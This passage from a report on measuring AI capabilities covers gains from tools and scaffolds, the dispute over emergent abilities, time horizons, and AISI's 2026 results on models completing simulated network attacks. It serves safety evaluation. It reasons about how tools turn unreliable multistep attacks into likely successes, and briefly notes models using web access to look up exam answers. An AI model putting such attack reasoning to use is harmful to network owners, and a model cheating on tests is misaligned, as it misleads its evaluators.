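Most of the estimated gains were above 5 and many were above 20. But Toolformer, a model that learned to use several tools, gained nothing on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions had an estimated gain above 3,900. That estimate is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the fine-tuning trained it to improve. The same model barely improved on many ordinary language tests.

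Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Very few organisations can train a leading model, but many could afford these sums. Labour adds to the cost. In one project, people checked 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

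Enhancements can also make each answer more expensive, as the table shows. The added cost matters much less to someone who needs a dangerous task done once than to a company serving millions of customers, because even 200 times the cost of one answer is tiny next to the cost of training.

Davidson and colleagues have low confidence in each individual estimate but think that together the estimates give a fair idea of the typical gain. That typical figure may well be too high, because researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. Davidson and colleagues also generally kept the highest gain when one test offered several comparisons. This makes sense when each comparison gives a lower bound on the gain, but otherwise it can inflate the estimate.

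Inefficient training also inflates these estimates. The estimate of 9 for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models. The largest had too little training for its size, so it scored lower than it should have and was easier for a smaller model to match. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer Anthropic models, the gains on seven of eight tests fell to between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, but the calculation gave 0.05. That estimate is meaningless because, without step-by-step reasoning, the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one. The newer tests involved less mathematics, so training doesn't explain the whole drop, but the drop does show that an estimated gain may not carry over to other models and tasks.

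Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when developers combine techniques, because two techniques often fix the same mistakes, but they had too few results to measure this. If the benefits didn't overlap, a browser worth 13 times the training computation and a selection method worth 26 times would together be worth 338 times. A gain on one test is also weak evidence of gains in other abilities, since a calculator mostly helps with arithmetic, while more training tends to improve a model at many things.

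### When the ratio has no meaning

A model with no clock can't tell the time, but one connected to a clock will be right every time. The gain in usefulness is obvious, but no amount of training would let a model without a clock reach the same score, so there is no *C′* and the ratio is undefined.

The same problem arises with more serious tasks. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots and used them to make several chemicals. A model that only produces text can describe such an experiment but can't carry it out. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimates for many of the scaffolding techniques they reviewed, and suggested comparing one agent with another instead of with a bare model.

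The ratio can also be very high because extra training hardly helps with a task. Suppose a tool raises a score from 40% to 45%, while ten times the training raises it only to 41%. The estimated gain would be enormous, even though the tool made only a modest difference.

A developer can't use compute-equivalent gain to decide in advance whether a new tool calls for retesting, because calculating the gain requires testing the model with the tool. For tools that let a model act in the world, the developer would have to examine what the system can do with them. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available enhancements and leaving a safety margin for later ones.

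### METR's experiment on improving agents

In 2024, METR measured the gains directly by comparing how many tasks different agents completed. The 195 tasks were moderately easy, and METR hadn't used them to develop the agents. They included repairing a faulty server, copying a simple online game and answering difficult science questions with the help of the web. Each agent had up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. METR left out LATS because LATS assumes that an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which the tasks didn't allow.

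METR first tested three versions of GPT-4 with the same basic scaffold, which could run commands and Python code. The original model, before OpenAI fine-tuned it to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version completed 30%. METR gives the increase as 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most advanced agent.

METR then tried to improve the agent built on the June version. It changed the prompts and the format of the tool calls, and added tools for browsing the web, editing files and viewing images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at each step and used a second model, which it had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%. With a margin of error of about six points on each figure, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

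For a rough comparison with Davidson and colleagues, suppose that GPT-4 used ten times GPT-3.5's training computation and that this accounted for about 26 points. A further 8 points would then be a compute-equivalent gain of about 2. This estimate also rests on only two data points and is no more reliable than the HotpotQA figure, but it is far below the gain of more than 10 from LATS on programming problems. The difference is probably because LATS could test many candidate programs before submitting one, while METR was trying to improve an agent across a wide range of tasks, many of which had no such check.

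METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to act as an agent, others can't easily make it dramatically more capable. The experiment supports this only for modest efforts, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, without access to its weights, and left many obvious techniques untried. Its tasks also weren't mainly about dangerous capabilities, which may have more room for improvement because OpenAI had less reason to train for them.

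Other features of the experiment probably exaggerated the gains. METR chose some tasks because a similar agent had already succeeded on at least one of them, which tends to widen the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two adapting its prompts to the original GPT-4, so the 5% is probably too low.

METR measured the value of better tools, not of tools in general, because even the basic agent had a command line, with which a capable model can do a great deal. The small gain therefore doesn't mean that tools add little. More equipment didn't always help. Two popular scaffolds written by others, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

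### Scores with and without tools in 2026

Since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, developers have trained their models extensively to use tools. The best recent comparisons come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many academic subjects. Every question has a fixed answer that a model could in principle give from memory, so a score without tools is meaningful.

R&D World (2026) collected the table's figures for four American models from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents. The figures for two DeepSeek models are DeepSeek's own, taken from *HLE With Tools* by LLM Reference, a site that tracks test results.

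| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.8% | 51.5% | 13.7 |

All six models did better with tools, and the three that were strongest without them gained least. Those three had fewer wrong answers to correct, but that explains only part of the pattern, since tools reduced Mythos 5's wrong answers by 13% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 30%. Perhaps the stronger models already knew more of what a search would have found. But six models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-5.5 gained much less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the two scored almost the same without tools.

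Differences between the developers' set-ups make such comparisons less reliable. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on one of Anthropic's reports, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and use up to three million tokens. DeepSeek didn't specify which tools its models had. Meta gave one of its models a command line and a browser. LLM Reference lists another result with a limit of one million tokens, but has no record of the scaffold for 11 of its 16 results. Even for a single model, part of the gain may come from extra computation rather than the tools, since working through search results takes many more tokens than answering from memory.

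Web access also lets a model look up the answers. When it tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the records for cheating. Such checks can miss cases. Anthropic (2026) lowered the score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three more. The correction is tiny, but it shows that a score with tools depends partly on how well the tester prevents and detects cheating.

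Scores with tools have continued to rise. The highest score LLM Reference listed in October 2026 was 70.0%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. To convert any of these gains into a compute-equivalent gain, we would need to know how much computation was used to train the models and how larger or smaller models trained in the same way scored.

The gap is much wider on tasks that depend on finding or processing outside information. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds facts that are hard to locate on the web. *Section 6*, from the same set of notes, reports that Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with tools and 24.0% with neither tools nor reasoning before it answered. The lower score suggests that some answers had leaked into its training data. Because the tester removed reasoning as well as tools, the 63-point difference overstates what the tools alone contributed.

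A stronger model can also make part of a scaffold unnecessary. When it announced Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that earlier Claude models had needed a complex scaffold to play Pokémon, while Fable 5 finished the game using only what it saw on the screen. But in another game, Slay the Spire, being able to save notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Davidson and colleagues had noticed in 2023 that larger models often gain more from enhancements, because smaller ones struggle to use them. As models improve, they may stop needing some tools and gain more from others.

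Fable 5's scores also varied widely on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 practical tasks involving PDF documents. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model passed 29.8% of them in the standard test, 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. If the Python run used the same scaffold, the scaffold accounts for 43 points of the 58-point gain and the tools for 15. None of these tests measures a dangerous capability, but on this one the same model could look poor or excellent depending on its scaffold and tools.

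## What counts as an abrupt jump

Fable 5's score on the PDF tasks rose from 29.8% to 87.6% between two set-ups of the same model. When people say that AI capabilities have jumped, they usually mean a difference between models, and they may mean any of four things. Larger models may be able to do something that smaller models of the same kind can't do at all. New models may improve on older ones faster than the previous trend. A capability may cross a level that matters in practice, such as the reliability an attacker needs. Or a result may be well above what people had forecast.

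Each of these can happen without the others. Suppose a company tests its newest model every quarter on a simulated bank theft, and the success rates are 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Anyone who extended the trend would have predicted the last figure. But if a gang makes money only when at least half its attempts succeed, the fourth model is the first one it can use. The models have crossed a practical threshold without breaking the trend or surprising anyone.

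If the rates were instead 1%, 2%, 3% and 12%, the trend would break, but the newest model would still be useless to the gang. The company might also train a small, a medium-sized and a large model in the same week and find that only the large one ever succeeds. That would be a sharp rise with size, but if a competitor's model had succeeded just as often a year earlier, it wouldn't break the trend over time and would surprise only people who hadn't heard about the competitor.

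### The dispute over emergence

Researchers have argued most about sharp rises in ability as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until their training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Sums with four or five digits needed more than ten times as many operations.

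One of their cases shows how a model's failure on a test can mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is used. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much computation in training, later did clearly better than chance.

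Some enhancements also work only above a certain scale. Prompting a model to reason step by step didn't help with maths problems until models were trained with about 10²³ operations. A developer who tried the technique only on small models would have concluded that it was useless.

Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring explained part of the pattern. On six of the tasks, small models scored close to chance, but the probability they gave to the right answer was already rising. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer doesn't show this progress. But Wei and colleagues doubted that scoring explained all of the pattern, because abrupt rises also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right.

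A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring was the main explanation for abrupt jumps. Suppose a task has *n* parts, and a model gets each part right with probability *p* but fails the task if it gets any part wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ. The table shows this chance for tasks with 10 and 32 parts.

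| Chance of getting each part right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that all 32 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 72% |

On a ten-part task, raising a model's accuracy on each part from 0.5 to 0.7 adds two correct parts on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of getting every part right, while the second adds 32. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 such tasks, a model at 0.5 has about a 91% chance of completing none of them, so testers would probably record a score of zero and conclude that it lacked the ability.

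Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability appeared suddenly when they counted only perfect answers, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each of the same answers. After generating more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict scoring.

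Multiple-choice scoring can also create a jump, because the model's choice flips as soon as the right answer becomes slightly more likely than the others. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, apparent jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer. They also deliberately created an apparent jump in a network that was gradually getting better at reading handwritten digits, by counting a success only when it read several digits in a row correctly.

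"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had listed there appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. How much this proves depends on how many of the tests use those methods.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey with almost the same title as the 2022 paper, argues that some tasks still show abrupt rises under other measures, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps, which divides the total gain by the size of a typical step. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, even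 though the largest model scored 70 points higher than the next largest.

### Tipping points under continuous measures

The strongest reply came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, in which Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The largest had about 100 times as many weights as the smallest. The researchers compared the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rather than by size. Models with the same loss got about the same test scores, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less.

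On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exams and two of maths problems), the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. At that loss, a model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly 11% on a typical prediction.

Du and colleagues then applied continuous measures to the two sets of exams. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, but a model can lower its Brier score just by becoming less confident. With four possible answers, a model that knows nothing about the subject averages 1.5 if it always picks an answer at random with complete confidence, and gets 0.75 if it gives every answer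 a probability of 25%. The models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the tipping point.

The need to learn how multiple-choice exams work can't alone explain the delay, because models improved steadily from the start on a reading test in a similar format. Du and colleagues think the exams and maths problems were harder.

These findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the way tests were scored created several well-known jumps, but they say models may have other abilities that really are emergent. Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until the loss was low enough, then rose gradually. A gradual rise like this is almost as hard to forecast as a sudden jump, because the flat scores before it don't show when it will start. Du and colleagues don't expect every larger model to reach new tipping points.

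*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends checking a claimed jump with different measures, prompts and subsets of the test, and looking for a mechanism inside the model that explains it. Du and colleagues changed the measure but didn't identify a mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. That suggests a real reorganisation, although a change in vocabulary is very different from a dangerous capability.

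### When the harm is all or nothing

A jump that comes from how a test is scored can still be a jump in danger. If an attack needs ten steps and is worthless without all of them, the right measure of the danger is *p*¹⁰, where *p* is the reliability on each step. That measure rises from 2.8% to 35% when *p* goes from 0.7 to 0.9. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about how a measure relates to actual mastery of a task.

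Other harms grow more smoothly. A model that writes slightly more convincing fraudulent emails will probably deceive slightly more people, so a continuous measure tracks the damage more closely. Testers therefore need to know what kind of harm concerns them before they can decide whether a sudden rise in the score matters.

The continuous measure is useful as a warning in both cases. Testers who see reliability on each step rise from 0.5 to 0.7 can calculate that at 0.9 the whole attack would succeed about a third of the time. The calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard and that mistakes are independent, which is rarely true of a real attack.

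### Time horizons

An agent can complete a task in many different ways, so testers often have no list of right tokens to compare its work with. One alternative is to ask how long the tasks are that it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation does this for tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people try most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

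chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is shorter. For example, if *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 30 minutes.

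A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people timed were new to the project, and somebody who knew it well would often be faster.

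The size of a jump in time horizon depends on whether one counts in hours or doublings. *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that the longest 50% horizon rose from about five hours, with Claude Opus 4.5, to about 12 hours in ten weeks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that if every extra hour is an equal advance, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it was only about one and a quarter doublings. Lewis argues that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of capability, so a test can show that one model is better than another but not really how much better.

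Doublings of a time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model could seem to improve abruptly just because it had reached a range where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

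### The hacking results of 2026

AISI, the British institute, measures time horizons for hacking at a stricter standard of 80% success. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

To estimate the trend, AISI takes the best models at each date and fits the curve

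*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start, *m* is the number of months since then and *d* is the time it takes the horizon to double. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either estimate implied. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

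It is also hard to say how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. The tests had become too easy, and a model's horizon can't be measured if it almost never fails. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well when AISI removed the token limit.

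The times for those six tasks are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest, and it has few human timings for the longest ones. Different long tasks could have moved the result in either direction. But the earlier trend does not depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The success rate on the 32-step simulated attack rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 between the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Under the formula *p*³², reliability on each step would have risen from about 96.3% to about 98.4%. These percentages are only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and the agent can sometimes repeat them, but they show how a small gain in skill could double the number of completed attacks.

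Luck could also explain the difference. If both versions really succeeded about half the time, ten attempts each would still produce a gap at least this large in about a quarter of comparisons. The case for a real improvement is stronger because the later version also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. The gain came from a newer version of the same model, so people who tested only at each release would have missed it.

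Whether these results were a jump depends on which of the four meanings one has in mind:

| Kind of jump | AISI's results |
|---|---|
| Sharp rise with size | Unknown, because AISI compared models by date rather than by size or training computation |
| Break in the trend | Yes for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, though its size and permanence were unclear |
| Crossing a practical threshold | Partly, since a model could now complete a whole attack, but on a network without defenders |
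| Surprise relative to a forecast | Yes for anyone who had extended the earlier curve, which AISI didn't offer as a forecast |

The evidence for a trend break is the most solid, because it comes from many tasks and two companies' models. The completed attack matters more for safety, because it shows that a model can carry out a whole operation, but it followed earlier gains. Opus 4.6 had already averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and models had gone from completing none of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025 to completing 73% with Mythos Preview.

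### Software tasks and the newer trend

Progress on software tasks is a useful comparison because the skills overlap with hacking but the tasks and testers are different. Using METR's published results, AISI calculated that 80% horizons on software had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

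METR needed the new tasks because its older set, like AISI's, had become too easy. It had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) reported in January that it had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much uncertainty in human timings matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's timings were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is more than four months of progress. Such an error affects every model alike, so it can change when a model seems to reach a given horizon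 without changing the growth rate.

The 3.6-month figure makes it less likely that the spring 2026 results were an isolated break, at least for software, because progress hasn't slowed to the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also supports a faster trend. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

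Progress was less impressive on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gains on tasks with checkable answers therefore don't guarantee the same gains on other tasks. Much of hacking is checkable, however, because an agent can usually see whether it has got into a system.

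### How far anyone can forecast a jump

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well simple curves predict later results. The research group fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for four measures of capability, then compared each curve's predictions with the later results. It then added one more result to the data and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

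On three of the four measures, including METR's time horizons, Epoch AI got the best predictions by fitting one straight line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. (For time horizons, a straight line means a constant doubling time.) Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

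This is encouraging for forecasts made after a break, because progress seems to have settled into a new, fairly regular trend, but it is much less informative about forecasting the break itself. In 2026, Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had mattered and chose a curve that allowed for them. Someone forecasting in early 2024 would have had to guess that developers would introduce such models, when they would do so, and how much the models would help.

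Individual forecasters have had trouble even over short periods. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, revised a set of predictions a month after making them because software agents had improved faster than expected. Estimates of the doubling time have also kept falling. METR's was about 7 months in March 2025, and AISI's fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026. Suppose the best models have a horizon of one hour and a developer considers eight hours dangerous. Reaching eight hours takes three doublings, which would take two years at AISI's November rate, 14 months at its February rate, and 11 months at METR's latest rate. A safety plan that assumed two years would be more than a year late if METR's latest rate were right.

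Forecasts can also be too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected METR horizons with the figures OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Everyday work is much messier than a test with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a model that jumps ahead on the test may not be much more useful in an office. An attacker's work may be messy too, so a threshold that looks close on a time-horizon chart could be further away in practice.

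Forecasters can give a reasonable range for average progress over the next few months if developers keep working roughly as they do now. They are much worse at predicting when a new method will change the rate, or which task a model will suddenly be able to finish. Epoch AI's fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on working under such tight limits.

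## Why access to tools can cause an abrupt jump

A model can also become able to finish a task when nobody has changed the model, because somebody has connected it to a tool that makes up for a weakness. The argument that this could be dangerous has four premises:

1. Many harmful projects consist of a long series of steps that must all succeed.
2. A model may do most of the steps well but be unable to do a few of them, or do them unreliably.
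3. A tool can do the missing steps, or let the model find and correct its mistakes.
4. People can add tools cheaply after a test.

If all four are true, testers could see almost no successes from a model that would succeed most of the time with one more tool. How often this happens depends on whether new tools fix the weakness that holds a model back and whether the model has the skill to use them.

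### Supplying a missing step

Suppose a project has 30 steps, and a model completes 29 of them 99% of the time but the other only 1% of the time. It will finish the project in about 0.7% of attempts. If a tool raises its success rate on the weak step to 99%, it will finish the project in about 74% of attempts. The average success rate per step rises only from 96% to 99%, so a tester who tracked the average would barely notice the change.

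Lin and Xu (2025) prove in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a tool can let a model produce solutions it would otherwise have almost no chance of producing. Their example is a task that depends on the output of a function whose results look random. A model without access to the function has to guess, and if the output has 20 binary digits, a guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. A model with access can call the function to get the output. In principle, access doesn't remove any of the model's existing abilities, because it can still ignore the function.

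That function is an idealisation, but an instrument reading or a file on someone else's computer has the same property, since a model can't work out its contents by reasoning alone. Other tasks are possible without a tool but take far too many tokens. Lin and Xu point out that a program to check ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out each check in words takes at least ten million. With any realistic token budget, only the model with an interpreter can finish.

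A dispute from 2025 shows the difference between being able to write down a method and being able to carry it out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models began to fail at seven or eight disks when they had to write out every move. Eight disks take 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came at about the 40th, long before the models ran out of space for their output. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which models instead wrote a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. The models could write down the method, and an interpreter could use it to produce the moves that they were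 bad at listing themselves.

Tools can also take over most of the work. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on attacking 40 simulated computer networks, and counted a network as a success if at least one of five attempts reached at least one target. The model succeeded in three networks when it wrote its own commands, and in 37 when it only chose what to do next and specialised programs carried out each action. Even with these programs, it reached every target in only nine networks. On a sample of ten networks, smaller models with the programs succeeded in nine, while larger models without them succeeded in two.

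This is a very large jump on a task close to a dangerous capability, but it only partly fits the argument. When models wrote their own commands, they completed between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks, so they were bad at most of the steps, not just a few. The model made the plan, and the programs did nearly all the skilled work of carrying it out. A tool that does enough of the work can evidently cause a jump even from a low starting point, though an expert has to write it first. The networks also had no defenders, and all their weaknesses were publicly known.

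### Finding and correcting errors

A tool that only detects whether a step has worked can have just as large an effect. Suppose a project has 30 steps and the model completes each one 90% of the time. It completes the whole project in 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of attempts. If a tool detects every failed step and the model can retry it once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Each step is then 99% reliable, and the project succeeds in 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, of attempts, even though the model itself hasn't improved.

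The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that a second try is as likely to work as the first, that the tool catches every failure, and that a failed try does no lasting damage. Real projects break all of these assumptions to some extent. If the tool catches only a share *d* of the failures, the reliability of each step is

0.9 + 0.1 × *d* × 0.9

and the result for the whole project changes as follows:

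| Share of failures caught | Reliability of each step | Success on all 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4% |
| Half | 94.5% | 18% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 43% |
| All | 99% | 74% |

Even a check that misses half the failures makes success more than four times as likely, but one that misses nearly all of them barely helps. In *To Run or Not to Run*, running code hardly helped the bug-fixing agents, probably because their own tests missed most of the bad fixes.

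The assumption about second tries also matters. A model that always completes 27 of the 30 steps and never completes the other three would still average 90%, but it could not finish by retrying and would need a tool that does those three steps.

The best evidence on error correction comes from mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on proving advanced results in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step of a proof. The models could test pieces of a proof on a scratchpad, build and check the complete proof, search a library of known results, and read and edit files. The researchers then took tools away from two models on the same 72 problems. The table gives the number of problems each model solved.

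| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 36 to 38 | 43 to 44 |
| No library search | 35 | 44 |
| No scratchpad | 36 | 45 |
| No full build | 24 | 39 |
| Neither scratchpad nor full build | 1 | 4 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Removing the scratchpad made no real difference to the models' results, and removing the full build made a moderate one, because each tool could replace much of what the other did. GPT-5.6 Sol even used the scratchpad to recreate the missing build function on 26 of the 72 problems. With both tools removed, the models failed almost completely. The value of a checking tool therefore depends heavily on whether the agent already has another one. Testers who gave these agents neither tool would have recorded only that failure, although adding either tool would have reversed it.

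Lean suits error correction unusually well, because the checker catches every invalid step and a failed attempt uses up only tokens. With all its tools, GPT-5.6 Sol typically used the scratchpad 36 times and the build function 20 times on each problem. The proofs are also long, and a single invalid line makes a proof fail. The strongest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 300 lines for the proofs it completed. Few harmful projects can be checked this well. Hackers often get quick feedback, but someone running a laboratory experiment may not find out for days whether it worked.

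*SimuVerity* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.8, which built simulation models of engineering systems. Its overall score was 78.46 with all its tools and 7.88 when it could still build and compile the models but not run them. The researchers had chosen ten tasks on which the agent did well with all its tools, so removing tools could lower the scores much more than raise them. Removing the whole special tool interface lowered the score less, to 18.23.

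Results like that are hard to interpret. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) points out that a tool often shows an agent the state of the system it is working on, as well as letting it act, so removing the tool also removes information. Testers can ignore this distinction if they only want to know what the agent can do with the tool, but they need to separate the two effects to predict what a different tool would add, because the new tool might let the agent act without showing it the system's state.

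### The skill to use a tool

To benefit from a tool, a model has to recognise when the tool would help, call it correctly and use the result. Weaker models often can't do this, although in principle a model can always ignore a tool that doesn't help.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught this skill to GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights. They gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system, which was itself another language model. The training had four stages:

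1. The model read ordinary web text and, guided by a few handwritten examples, suggested places where a call to a tool might help.
2. Software ran the suggested calls.
3. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the next words clearly easier for the model to predict, compared with no call or a call without a result.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the same text with the surviving calls inserted.

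For example, a sentence might say that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator call that returns 0.29 just before the percentage makes "29%" much easier to predict, so the call would be kept without anyone having to label it as useful.

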